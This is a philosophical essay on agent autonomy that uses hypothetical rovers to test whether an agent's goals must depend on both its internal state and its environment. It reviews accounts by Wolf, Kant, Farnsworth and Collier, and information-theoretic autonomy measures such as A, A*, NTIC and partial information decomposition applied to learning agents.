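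The answer about authorisation is better because, on that account, the failure lies in the agent's own commitments. It would apply to the sealed rover if its ultimate objective were to stay in operation and it approved of exploring only as a means to that. Once the chargers had moved, its approval would no longer cover what it was doing. But if exploring were its ultimate objective, the argument would not apply. The first premise therefore seems most secure for agents whose current goals serve a further purpose that depends on the facts.

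Wolf's work offers contested support for this claim. She holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Her best-known example is JoJo, a dictator's son who endorses his father's evil values but is insane. She thinks he is not responsible, even though his actions express his deepest self. Her appeal to ordinary intuitions may be mistaken, because *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) presents experimental data that do not seem to support it. However, *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* cites JoJo and concedes that standard deep-self theories tend to hold the wrong people responsible.

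Wolf's claim is about responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza explain that she does not think responsibility requires autonomy, by which she means ultimate control by a self that nothing external determines. They call her own view heteronomous. Citing her is therefore not enough to support the claim that a will unresponsive to reasons is not self-governed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to reasons-responsive accounts with the case of Othello, who murders Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. It argues that Othello is the author of his action even if jealousy made him incapable of responding to the evidence. This is a good objection to the reasons-responsive theory, but it does not affect the condition, which requires only that the world can change an agent's goals, not that it does so for good reasons. Othello's goal changes a great deal because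 of Iago's hints and a misplaced handkerchief.

### Goals that never change

A goal that never changes may still depend on the agent's environment. Suppose a lexicographer spends fifty years on a dictionary of her grandmother's language and turns down a dozen better-paid jobs. Her goal never changes, and she seems more self-directed than most people. But she would have stopped if a colleague had published the same dictionary first, or if her daughter had needed full-time care. Her case is therefore consistent with the claim that an autonomous agent's goals must depend partly on its environment.

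The same distinction applies to rovers. A two-factor rover on a very sunny plain might never fall below 70 per cent charge, and so would explore for its whole working life. A rover whose goal variable engineers had permanently set to 0 would do the same. To tell them apart, someone would have to drain both batteries to 40 per cent and put a charger five metres away, in which case only the two-factor rover would turn back.

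If nothing could have changed the lexicographer's goal, not even someone else's finished dictionary, the condition implies that she is not autonomous with respect to it. Her devotion would look rather like a compulsion. But if she has thought about her life and approves of it, Frankfurt's followers have a reasonable case for disagreeing.

The phrase "could have changed" needs a careful reading. Greenspan describes Frankfurt's examples of people who act for their own reasons while, unknown to them, other causes would otherwise have produced the same action. Frankfurt used them to argue that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. Suppose the two-factor rover on the sunny plain has a chip, hidden by its manufacturer, that would force its goal to exploring if the rule ever called for recharging. The chip never acts, so the rule still produces the goal as before, but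 no change in the world could now alter that goal. It would be odd if an idle chip deprived the rover of autonomy. A defender of the condition should therefore apply it to the process that actually sets the goal and ignore backups that play no part.

Promises are a harder case. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will visit her mother every Sunday, and he goes whatever the weather, his health or his mood. On a given Sunday, his circumstances have almost no effect on his goal. But he made the promise because of his friend's situation, and he could have refused. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) defends the thesis that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he was able to act otherwise on some occasion. The thesis does not require that occasion to be the time of the action. If the same is true of autonomy, the man's choice to make the promise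 might be enough to make his Sunday visits self-governed.

This must have some limit, because people can also govern themselves by abandoning their plans, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If the mother asked the man to stop coming and he stopped, his goal was responsive all along, even if he had promised to come "whatever happens". If he kept knocking on her old door after she moved to another town, he would be following his past self much as the timer rover follows its clock.

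Immanuel Kant, who did much to shape the philosophical idea of autonomy, poses the most direct challenge. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law. This law says, roughly, that one should act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow, and it binds all rational beings whatever their circumstances and desires. A will directed by anything else, including its own appetites, is heteronomous. By this standard the two-factor rover is heteronomous on two counts, because it follows both its need for charge and the presence of a charger.

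But a law that never changes can produce different goals in different situations. A person who always helps those in need may dive into a river on Monday and lend money on Tuesday. The two-factor rover's rule also stays the same while its goal changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who follow Kant argue that facts about a situation do not by themselves determine what anyone should do, because the agent still has to decide what significance to give them. On this view, circumstances can affect an autonomous agent's goals without governing her. Some of Kant's duties are less flexible, such as his rule that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding. But this rule only forbids lying, and the person who answers the door must still decide whether to stall, shut the door or shout for help.

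The remaining disagreement is about the law itself. Kant locates autonomy in a law that no circumstance can alter, whereas the condition applies to goals and does not require the rule behind them to change. Wolf doubts that even reason would give an agent ultimate control because, as Fischer and Ravizza report her argument, an agent lacks such control if she cannot help having reason and cannot help acting on the motives it generates. This is close to the complaint about the inner commander, with reason in place of the clock, but an agent guided by reason, unlike one driven by the clock, can take into account that the charger is under the sand.

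## What it means for a goal to depend on agent and environment together

A log of a rover's movements is not enough to determine what sets its goal, so a definition of joint dependence should use interventions, which are deliberate changes to one thing while everything else relevant stays fixed.

### The definition

Write the goal signal as

g = f(s, e)

Here g is the goal signal, s is the agent's state, e is the environment's state, and f is the rule that turns the two into a goal. The goal signal depends jointly on agent and environment if both of these hold:

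- for some environment e, there are agent states s₁ and s₂ such that f(s₁, e) ≠ f(s₂, e)
- for some agent state s, there are environments e₁ and e₂ such that f(s, e₁) ≠ f(s, e₂)

For the two-factor rover, s is the battery percentage and e is the distance in metres to the nearest charger. The rover meets the first requirement because f(40, 5) ≠ f(80, 5), and the second because f(40, 5) ≠ f(40, 50). One such example is enough for each requirement. If the rule is partly random, we have to compare probabilities instead. The coin rover's goal might change after someone moves a charger, but the probabilities stay at one half.

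The word "some" makes the definition too broad unless s and e have limits. Extreme heat can disturb a clock, so even the timer rover's goal depends on its environment if any environment is allowed. An engineer could also rewrite the reflex rover's software, and its goal would then depend on a change inside it. The natural remedy is to count only the conditions and states that occur during the agent's ordinary operation. The two-factor rover's 20 per cent threshold never changes while it runs, so it belongs to f, not s.

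Holding s fixed causes a subtler problem. The rover's range finder is part of the rover. If s includes the current reading, then nobody can move the charger and hold s fixed without also freezing the reading, and the goal will not change. By that standard no agent's goal would ever depend on its environment, because the environment affects the goal only by way of the agent's insides. Adding times solves this:

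g(t+1) = f(s(t), e(t))

The agent's state at time t is what the agent contributes before new sensory input arrives. The step from t to t+1 must be long enough for a signal to travel from the sensors to the goal variable.

Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment that comes close to this test. A simulated robot chose between two lights, A and B, over 100 trials, and tended to keep the same preference for dozens of trials before switching. The experimenters recorded its neural and bodily state at four points in the series, then restarted it from each state with the lights in many positions. From one state it went to B almost wherever the lights were, and from another it nearly always went to A. From the other two, its choice varied with the lights' positions. So changing either the lights' positions or the robot's starting state, while keeping the other fixed, could change its target. No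 single variable stored the goal, so the experimenters had to infer it from the robot's movements. They had not yet tried disturbing its internal workings directly with noise or lesions.

### Adding and interacting

The definition leaves open how the two influences combine. The simplest way is to add them. Let b be the battery percentage, let c be the number of chargers within ten metres, and let the rover recharge whenever an urge U exceeds 80, where

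U = (100 − b) + 40c

With no charger nearby, the rover recharges below 20 per cent. With one nearby, it recharges below 60 per cent. This is the two-factor rule, except at exactly 60 per cent. But multiplying gives the same result:

U = (100 − b)(1 + c)

With at most one charger in range, the two rovers always have the same goal. But if a rover with a full battery has three chargers around it, the additive rule gives an urge of 120, so the rover tries to recharge, while the multiplied rule gives an urge of 0, so it explores. Each charger adds 40 to the urge under the additive rule, whatever the battery level. Under the multiplied rule, a charger adds 90 when the battery is at 10 per cent and nothing when it is full, so the charger's effect depends on the battery level. In general, two influences add if U can be written as p(s) + q(e), and otherwise they interact.

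Interaction can even reverse the effect of a stimulus. The version of Di Paolo and Iizuka's shape-catching agent that supplies its own goal signal contains a circuit that oscillates until a falling shape comes into view. The circuit then settles at a high or low value, depending on where it was in its cycle. The same circle can therefore make the agent catch circles on one occasion and diamonds on another. Under an additive rule, a given stimulus would always push the agent in the same direction.

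There is some reason to think that autonomy needs interaction. With enough chargers around, the additive rover becomes a reflex rover, which is essentially González Pérez and colleagues' objection to adding need and stimulus. But the oscillating agent shows that interaction doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Its phase is unrelated to which shape is worth catching, and Di Paolo and Iizuka remark that an observer could call it "capricious". The rover's battery level at least reflects how the rover is doing. It seems best to count both additive and interactive rules as joint dependence, and to treat interaction as a further virtue that some agents have.

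### Being told and being informed

An operator's message reaches a rover through its environment, just as light from a charger does, so both are part of e. Suppose a rover recharges when its battery falls below 20 per cent and otherwise does whatever the operator orders. Its goal changes with its battery level and with the messages it receives, so it satisfies the definition, even though it only follows orders over four-fifths of its battery's range.

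Whether a message is an instruction depends on how the receiver uses it, not on its wording. "A storm is coming" works as an order if the rover's software sends the rover home whenever it receives any message. "Come back now" could be useful evidence of a storm to a rover that has learned that the operator sends this message only when she sees one. Two tests help to show how a receiver is using a message.

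Two tests can distinguish a message that gives the rover information from one that gives it an order. The first is whether the rover's own sensors could have replaced the message. If the operator reports a charger five metres away, the range finder could have supplied the same fact, with the same effect on the goal, but no view of the terrain could replace a bare order to recharge. The second is how the rover responds when its sensors contradict the message. If the range finder shows no charger within fifty metres, a rover that uses the message as information can discount it, while a rover under orders sets off anyway.

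The rover that accepted requests to explore only when its "hunger" was low fails both tests, because nothing it could see would replace the request or discredit it. So it receives instructions, though it can refuse them. The bookkeeper is different because she treats the manager's instruction as information about what the manager wants, which she could learn just as well from a colleague.

Information can also be a means of control. An operator with a fake beacon could make a charger seem to appear and disappear, and so switch the two-factor rover's goal while its battery was at 40 per cent. But she could not stop it from recharging at 10 per cent or make it recharge at 80. In state s, she can produce only the goals that f(s, e) yields for some e. With the commanded rover, she can produce either goal at any time. Joint dependence thus limits what a deceiver can do, but it does not make an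 agent safe from deception.

A physical push differs from a message or a fake beacon. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries away from the shore with one who swims out to escape the noise of children playing. Something outside directs both swimmers, but only the second case counts as agency on their account, because there the swimmer's own wish for quiet governs the movement. They hold that agency increases as guidance comes more from inside. Even so, their second swimmer illustrates joint dependence, because it takes both the wish for quiet and the noise to give the swimmer a reason to leave.

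### Signals in place of pushes

Farnsworth offers a physical explanation of how an environment can affect an agent without controlling it. An agent with no links to its surroundings could not respond to them, but he thinks direct causal links would let the surroundings control it. His solution is the transducer, a device that carries a pattern from one physical medium into another, as a microphone turns changes in air pressure into changes in voltage. On his account, forces act only within their own medium, so only the pattern crosses into the agent. There it serves as a signal, and the response to it "may become optional".

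In *How biological codes break causal chains to enable autonomy for organisms*, Farnsworth (2023) restates the argument in Aristotle's terms. An efficient cause makes something happen, and a formal cause is a pattern. Farnsworth takes an efficient cause to be a pattern that physical force has empowered. A pattern has this power only within the physical domain that embodies it. A code translates the pattern from one domain into another, so it can widen or narrow what the pattern can affect. Receptors at a cell's boundary embody such a code, so outside events become, in Farnsworth's words, "contingent influences, rather than controls". Codes also let a cell store information in an inactive form and use it under its own control. The genetic code, for example, keeps the information in DNA apart from the machinery that uses it until the cell translates it into protein.

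*How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) discusses an example from bacteria. A sensor protein registers a stimulus and adds a phosphate group to another protein, which then changes what the cell does. The stimulus triggers the change but doesn't supply the force for it.

But all of this is also true of ordinary machines. A thermostat turns warmth into an electrical signal, and the warmth itself does not drive the boiler. The reflex rover's camera turns a beacon's light into numbers, and the light itself does not turn the wheels. Yet the rover's goal becomes recharge whenever the beacon appears. A transducer allows a response to be optional without guaranteeing that it is. Farnsworth would probably accept this, since he expects robots to have many transducers. He denies them free will mainly because they did not construct themselves.

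It is also doubtful that transducers break causal chains. A solar cell's current gets its energy from the light the cell detects. Even when the power comes from elsewhere, ordinary physical causes connect each step to the next, and anyone who knew the signal and the agent's inner state could, noise aside, predict the response. A transducer often lets an outside event trigger a response without powering it. A tripwire does that too, since a light tug sets off a large explosion, but the explosion isn't optional. "Optional" makes most sense if it means that the same signal would have led to a different response had the agent's state been different, which is the requirement that s affect g. So the transducer argument helps to explain how a physical system can meet the condition, but it is not a separate test for organisms.

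Codes do not seem to distinguish organisms from everything else either. In *Ensuring Wholeness*, Gahrn-Andersen and Prinz (2023) hold that the principles of code biology also apply to non-biological organisation and across the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Farnsworth could reply that a cell's codes belong to it in a way that a rover's software does not. But he also observes that the bacterium *E. coli* cannot alter the inherited information in its signalling system, except by selecting among its components. In that respect its rule is about as fixed as the two-factor rover's.

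### Memory and time span

Suppose a rover surveyed its plain on Monday and stored the position of every charger. Since then it has set its goal from its battery level and this map, without looking again. On Thursday someone moves the nearest charger, and the goal stays the same. If we consider only changes made on Thursday, the goal depends on the rover alone. If we consider the whole week, it depends on both the rover and its environment, because a different charger position on Monday would have changed Thursday's goal.

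This is a general feature of memory, which Farnsworth sets out using the theory of automata. A system's response can depend on the present stimulus and on every stimulus it has ever received. To avoid an endless list, he sorts past histories into groups that have the same effect on all future responses, and treats each group as one internal state. In the notation used here, the agent's state then follows a rule of its own:

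s(t+1) = h(s(t), e(t))

So the state at any moment is a condensed record of earlier environments and the agent's initial state. The rover's builders, who were also outside it, fixed that initial state. If the time span reaches back far enough, nothing purely internal is left, and every deterministic agent is externally determined. Farnsworth links this to the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that free will would require an agent to cause itself, which is impossible. Within a nanosecond, however, no sensor reading can reach the goal variable, so every agent is internally determined.

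Joint dependence therefore needs a stated time span. A sensible choice is the period during which the agent holds the goal, from adopting it to achieving it or giving it up. The goal then depends on the environment only if a change in the world during that period could still alter it. By this standard, Monday's map is not enough to make Thursday's goal depend on the environment, which fits the earlier complaint that the timer rover could not correct itself.

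Old maps are also risky in practice. Babcock and McShea point out that an insect steering by a built-in map would go wrong whenever the map failed to match the ground. Dung beetles steer by polarised light from the sky, and when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could not find their way from the dung pile. (This concerns how a beetle stays on course, rather than how it comes by the goal of getting away.)

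Changing the time span does not always change whether an agent meets the condition. For example, an operator might upload the order "explore at noon" at dawn and then leave. Over the minutes around noon, the order is part of the rover's state and nothing outside affects the goal, so the rover resembles the timer rover. Over a span that begins before dawn, it resembles the commanded rover. The rover fails the condition over both spans. This is the right result, because storing an order for six hours does not make the order the rover's own.

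Memory also matters for numerical measures of autonomy. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) take into account the environment's whole history, not only its present state. They also start from a division between system and environment that is open to dispute.

### Where the agent ends

The two-factor rover can receive three different verdicts without any change to its hardware or software:

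| Where the boundary runs | Relevant factors inside | Relevant factors outside | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the processor | None | Battery level, distance to a charger | External determination |
| Around the rover | Battery level | Distance to a charger | Joint dependence |
| Around the rover, the plain and its chargers | Battery level, distance to a charger | None | Internal determination |

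The boundary can also include people. Farnsworth argues that a Mars rover is not independent on its own, because people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goal. The rover together with its human design team, however, does seem to be independent. Including the operator would also let the commanded rover pass the test when its operator watches the battery and a map of chargers, because the combined system generates its own goal signal, which depends on its state and its surroundings. Almost any remote-controlled machine could pass in this way as part of some larger system.

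One response is that whether something is autonomous depends on where we draw the system's boundary, so anyone asking the question must first specify the system. This removes the contradiction, since the rover and the rover with its operator are different systems. But it does not explain why some boundaries matter more than others. If a husband makes all his wife's decisions, the couple's self-governance as a unit does not make up for her lack of it. She is a proper subject of the question in her own right, and it is much less obvious that a rover is.

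Di Paolo and Iizuka think that most artificial agents do not produce their own boundaries. They call their self-instructing agent a system "by convention" because its unity depends on the designer's point of view. Like Farnsworth, they want a system's boundary to come from its own activity, as a living cell's does when the cell maintains itself. But even living things do not always have a clean boundary. Farnsworth notes that a cell in an animal's body has its own membrane but is controlled by the whole organism, and he concludes that causal autonomy can be partial.

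### Closed or open to information

Theories in which a system defines itself have tended to exclude the environment. Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, objects that two early accounts made autonomous systems "dynamically closed to information". One was Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's autopoiesis, in which a system continually produces itself. The other was the biologist Robert Rosen's closure to efficient causation, in which, roughly, whatever produces an organism's parts is itself a product of that organism. In a project description from the same year, Collier explains that closure makes a system a distinct individual, but an autonomous agent must also interact with the world, so an adequate account of closure has to allow for outside influence.

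In the mailing list post *Information, autopoiesis, life and semiosis (Part I)*, Collier (2004) also criticises Maturana's definition of the environment as anything an organism could interact with, given its internal organisation. Collier thinks this definition includes both too much and too little. He adds that outside influences can reorganise an autonomous system. If so, the organism's present organisation cannot permanently limit what may affect it.

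On Collier's account, an autonomous system uses its own information to modify itself and its environment to improve its chances of survival. It modifies its basic functions in response to "both environmental and internal stimuli". He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how organised the system is relative to its interactions with its environment.

This is close to joint dependence, but it differs in what has to change. The two-factor rover responds to both kinds of stimulus, but it only switches between two goals, and its basic functions stay the same. Collier also requires the organisation of internal processes to be the dominant factor in the system's self-preservation. The definition of joint dependence does not specify how much the agent and the environment must each contribute, so a rover whose goal depended on its battery only when its charge was between 19 and 20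 per cent would still satisfy it.

Di Paolo and Iizuka think an autonomous system must be open to its environment because a closed system cannot determine itself. Collier's account suggests a simpler reason. If autonomy serves survival, a system must be open because a closed one is likely to die when conditions change. This reason is easier to defend, but it applies only where conditions do change.

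Farnsworth writes that living things need "informational closure", by which he means that they must embody information about their environment, including what they gain by sensing it, so that they can respond to it appropriately and autonomously. An organism that is closed in this sense still takes in information from outside all the time, but its own organisation determines what it does with that information.

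## Measuring how far a system determines itself

A rover might recharge whenever a charger is near, and otherwise only when its battery is between 19 and 20 per cent. It meets the definition of joint dependence, although its battery level has little effect on when it recharges. Several researchers have tried to replace this kind of yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. Most use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948.

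### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain something is. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. For a variable X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all the values X can take. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The timer rover spends a sixth of each hour recharging, so the entropy of its goal is 0.65 bits. This is less than the 1 bit of a fair coin, because someone who guessed "exploring" would usually be right.

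Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The term H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Anyone who can read the timer rover's clock knows the rover's goal, so the clock and the goal share all 0.65 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the goal carries just as much information about the clock, and we cannot tell from this number which of them affects the other.

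Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third thing, Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

For example, open umbrellas are good evidence that the pavement is wet, but they add very little for someone who already knows it is raining.

### What the surroundings leave open

Bertschinger and colleagues offer a tentative measure of autonomy, which is the information that a system's present state carries about its next state for someone who knows the history of the environment. If Sₙ is the system's state at step n and E is that history, the measure is

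A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | E) = H(Sₙ₊₁ | E) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, E)

The two terms on the right correspond to two ideas about autonomy. H(Sₙ₊₁ | E) is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains when the environment's whole history is known. If it is zero, the environment determines the system's behaviour. If it is large, the system has what Bertschinger and colleagues call non-heteronomy. H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, E) is the uncertainty that remains when the system's current state is also known. Subtracting it leaves only the uncertainty that the current state resolves, which measures self-determination. A system therefore scores well if its environment leaves its next state uncertain and its current state resolves that uncertainty.

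Non-heteronomy alone would not be enough, because it does not rule out randomness. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, by Biehl and Polani, says that something acts if it could have gone on differently in exactly the same environment. It shows that this is equivalent to non-heteronomy in a standard model of an agent and its environment. Random events can then count as actions, which Biehl and Polani admit is counterintuitive, and they leave it to a separate account of entities or goals to exclude them. The subtraction in the 2008 measure deals with the problem directly. If a rover sets its goal by tossing a fresh coin, both terms are 1 bit and the score is 0, which fits the earlier point that a random outcome is not a choice.

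The measure applies to a system's whole state, but the condition is about goals. A reflex rover that stores the locations of rocks might score highly because its memory persists from one minute to the next, even though a lamp sets its goal. To test the condition, we can apply the same formula to the goal signal g, with s for the rover's state and e for its environment. The agent's contribution is I(g; s | e), the information about the goal that its state adds when the environment is already known. The environment's contribution is I(g; e | s).

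### Scoring the rovers

Let s be 1 when the battery is low and e be 1 when a charger is near. Suppose each is 1 half the time, independently of the other. The table compares five ways of setting the goal.

| When the rover recharges | Agent's contribution (bits) | Environment's contribution (bits) | Uncertainty left over (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charger is near (g = e) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The battery is low (g = s) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
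| Exactly one of these is true (g = s XOR e) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are true (g = s AND e) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A fresh coin lands heads | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The figures for AND are averages over two equally likely situations. When no charger is near, the rover explores whatever its battery level, so its state contributes 0 bits. When a charger is near, the battery level determines the goal, so the rover's state contributes 1 bit. The agent's average contribution is therefore 0.5 bits, and the same reasoning gives 0.5 bits for the environment.

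When the goal is the XOR of whether the battery is low and whether a charger is near, knowing only one of these facts gives no information about the goal, so I(g; s) and I(g; e) are both zero. But once one fact is known, the other determines the goal, so each contributes 1 bit. The two contributions add up to 2 bits although the goal has only 1 bit of entropy, so they are not shares of a total.

Applied to goals, the 2008 measure counts only the agent's contribution. The rover that consults only its battery gets the maximum score, and the AND rover gets half of it. The formula gives a higher score for independence from the environment and for control by the system's own state, but not for responsiveness to the environment. Anyone who accepts the case against internal determination needs both the agent's and the environment's contributions to be positive.

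A simple way to do this is to take the smaller of the two. The rovers in the table would then score 0, 0, 1, 0.5 and 0. The two-factor rover has three bands of battery charge. If it spends equal time in each and a charger is near half the time, its battery contributes 0.92 bits and the charger 0.33, so the rover scores 0.33. The rover that responds to its battery charge only between 19 and 20 per cent scores about 0.04 if every level of charge is equally common, which seems fair given how little its battery matters.

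But this number measures only dependence, so a system can score high and still behave badly. The XOR rover has the highest score in the table, yet it drives away from a charger when its battery is low and stops to recharge when its battery is full.

The scores also depend on how often each situation arises. If the AND rover's battery were low only a tenth of the time, the charger's contribution would fall from 0.5 bits to 0.1 under the same rule. The two-factor rover on the sunny plain would score zero on every measure, because its goal never varies. The condition concerns what could change the goal, so it is better to set the battery and the charger deliberately, as in the definition by intervention, than only to observe them. Even then, the scores depend on how often the experimenter chooses to try each setting.

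### When the agent changes its surroundings

According to Bertschinger and colleagues, their measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment. Real agents usually can, and then the measure may attribute to the environment what the agent itself caused.

Suppose the timer rover's clock also controls a lamp on the plain, turning it on just before each switch to recharging and off just before each switch to exploring. The lamp now predicts the goal perfectly, so the clock gives no further information about the goal to someone who can see the lamp. The agent's measured contribution is therefore zero, even though the lamp has no effect on the goal. A log of the lamp and the goal would look the same for a reflex rover whose goal was set by a lamp on somebody else's timer.

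For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and using the plain mutual information between successive states:

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

This correctly gives the timer rover credit for its clock, but it also gives the reflex rover credit that should go to its lamp. If the lamp has a 90 per cent chance of staying as it is from one minute to the next, the rover's successive goals share 0.53 bits of information, even though the lamp determines every goal. To choose between A and A*, an investigator must already know whether the system or its environment is in control, which is much of what the investigator wanted to find out.

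Bertschinger and colleagues accept that when a system and its environment influence each other, observation alone doesn't show which one caused a correlation. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, make this their main objection to measures of this kind, and favour disturbing the system to see how it responds. (Di Paolo also co-formulated the condition.) Bertschinger and colleagues had already proposed a similar remedy, a "causal" version of their measure for cases where the investigator knows how the system and environment interact. In the lamp example, turning the lamp off by hand would change the reflex rover's goal but not the timer rover's.

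The causal version does not settle every case. When system and environment interact synergetically, as in XOR, Bertschinger and colleagues say that causation cannot be attributed to either alone. This is a problem for measuring self-determination, but much less of one for the condition that an agent's goals depend on both itself and its environment, because a goal that neither could have fixed alone clearly depends on both.

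Some other measures avoid these problems by answering a different question or by simplifying this one. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, proposes "G-autonomy", which measures how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future over predictions from external variables alone. It uses regression, so it is easier to estimate from data. But an ordinary linear regression would find no dependence in the XOR rover, whose goal is uncorrelated with its battery and with the charger. Empowerment is the most information that an agent could send through its actions into its own later sensor readings, so it measures the agent's control over its surroundings. A commanded rover with a powerful digger could have high empowerment and still take every goal from its operator.

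To measure how integrated a system is, Aguilera and Di Paolo replace the signals on some of its internal connections with noise and record how much its later behaviour changes. This follows integrated information theory, which uses similar cuts for the same purpose. In simple models, their measure could distinguish an agent from its environment. This helps to decide where the agent ends, but a highly integrated agent could still take its goals from its environment.

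### Closed systems that know their surroundings

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use A and A* to look for individuals in biological data, without assuming beforehand that the individuals are organisms. They start with everything that the system and its environment together reveal about the system's next state. This total can be split in two ways, depending on which side gets the credit first, and the two ways must agree:

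A* + nC = A + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ)

Here A takes into account only the environment's present state, Eₙ. The new term, nC, is non-closure, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), which is the information that flows in from the environment and can't be predicted from the system's own state. If nC is zero, the system is informationally closed.

A system can be closed in a trivial way, by having nothing to do with its surroundings. To pick out the more interesting cases, Krakauer and colleagues subtract nC from the information that the environment carries about the system's next state. Rearranging the equation gives non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC:

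NTIC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) − nC = A* − A

Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) is high when a system is closed but its state reflects the environment, as if the system contained a model of the environment and didn't need to observe it.

When the satellite beams down power for the last ten minutes of every hour, the timer rover's goal can be predicted perfectly from either its clock or the beam, so A* is 0.65 bits, A is zero and NTIC is 0.65 bits. The figures would be the same for a rover that ignored its clock and followed the beam, or for one that recharged only when the clock and the beam agreed. NTIC measures how well an agent fits its environment, but when the fit is perfect, observers cannot tell from a record of the agent's behaviour whether its goals come from the agent, the environment or both.

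If the agent's state and the environment are independent, as in the table, NTIC for the goal cannot be positive. For XOR, A* is 0 and A is 1, so NTIC (A* − A) is −1. Krakauer and colleagues give XOR as the standard case in which A* is smaller than A. Oddly, they later expect A* − A to be high when an individual and its environment enter into "complex synergistic relationships". Perhaps they mean close cooperation, such as that between members of a colony, because synergy in the technical sense lowers A* − A.

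Krakauer and colleagues take a high nC as a sign that the investigator has picked the wrong unit and is looking at a collection of poorly integrated parts. For a goal signal, nC is the environment's contribution, which the condition requires to be above zero. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Krakauer and colleagues want to explain how an individual persists. A fox's body tomorrow is largely predictable from its body today, while its goal over the next minute may depend on whether a rabbit appears. The environment could well add little to predictions of an autonomous agent's body and still help determine its goals.

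Krakauer and colleagues also suggest a procedure for finding where an individual ends. The investigator keeps adding variables to the system until they no longer improve predictions of its future. Adding an animal's metabolism to its movements should help, but adding the limbs of a second animal probably won't. The stopping rule is needed because neither A nor A* can fall when the system grows. The reflex rover, for example, scores zero alone and 1 bit together with its chargers. The procedure could also treat a commanded rover and its operator as one individual, because including her makes the rover's next goal far easier to predict, but that would not make the rover itself more autonomous.

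### Agents that learn

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tracked these measures in agents as they learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error at obtaining a reward. They also used a finer tool, partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about a third variable into four parts:

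- what only the agent's state supplies
- what only the environment supplies
- what either would supply, called shared information
- what only the two together supply, called synergistic information

On this analysis, A is the agent's unique information plus the synergistic part, and A* is its unique information plus the shared part. NTIC is the shared part minus the synergistic part, so it is negative for XOR, where all the information is synergistic. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the parts, but Ingel and colleagues obtained similar results with two methods.

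Ingel and colleagues' first agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. Food appeared in one of the corners and had a fixed chance of vanishing at each step until the agent reached it. The agent gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move. They first used the agent's location as its state, but the results were hard to interpret. They then used the set of corners the agent was heading towards, because this indicates its intention. The experiment is unusually relevant to the condition because the agent's destination is close to a goal signal.

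When the food had a 4 per cent chance of vanishing at each step, the best strategy was always to go after it. When the chance was 10 per cent, it was better to go only if the food was close. As training went on, the agent's destination and the food's location came to share more information, but A and A* fell towards the end. In the 4 per cent case, the agent's unique information ended at zero. The fully trained agent went wherever the food was, much like the reflex rover with its beacons. At least in this task, the agent's destination depended more on its surroundings as it became more skilled. Ingel and colleagues explain the fall in A and A* by arguing that optimal behaviour leaves less room for autonomy.

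In the second task, the agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of symbols (2, 1, 1) by choosing the matching action at each step. This required memory because the pattern was hidden on some passes. Ingel and colleagues varied the probability of hiding it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained 30 agents from different random starting points at each level. The agents were neural networks with a memory, and the experimenters treated the contents of that memory, sorted into 15 bins, as the agent's state.

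A made up only a small part of the total information about the agent's next state when the pattern was hidden on no more than half of the passes, but most of it when the pattern was hidden more often. This share rose almost steadily with the probability of hiding, while the raw value of A did not, because the total was falling. The conclusion that these agents became more autonomous therefore depends on using the share.

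Ingel and colleagues then disturbed the agents' surroundings in two tests. In the first, they swapped each visible symbol for the wrong one with a 20 per cent probability. Agents with more unique information coped better, and the correlation was stronger where the pattern had more often been hidden in training. This is good evidence that unique information reflects a real reliance on memory. In the second test, they changed the pattern itself to 2, 2, 2. The information measures had no interesting relationship with success here. Most of the agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they could not, so they still responded to their surroundings even though they could manage without them.

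Ingel and colleagues suspect that unique information may be a better measure of autonomy than A in tasks like this one, because it leaves out the synergistic part, though they call the question open. For the condition, it would be a worse measure. The AND rover recharges only when its battery is low and a charger is near, which is a reasonable rule. But its battery and the charger have the same statistical relationship to its goal, so by the main method that Ingel and colleagues use, neither supplies any unique information, and the rover would get the same score as one that tossed a coin.

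### Old readings and old coin tosses

The agents in the pattern task scored well by remembering a pattern they had learned from the environment. It is debatable whether this makes them more self-determined. Bertschinger's 2009 research report mentions a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and an experiment with simulated evolution suggests the relationship may be too close.

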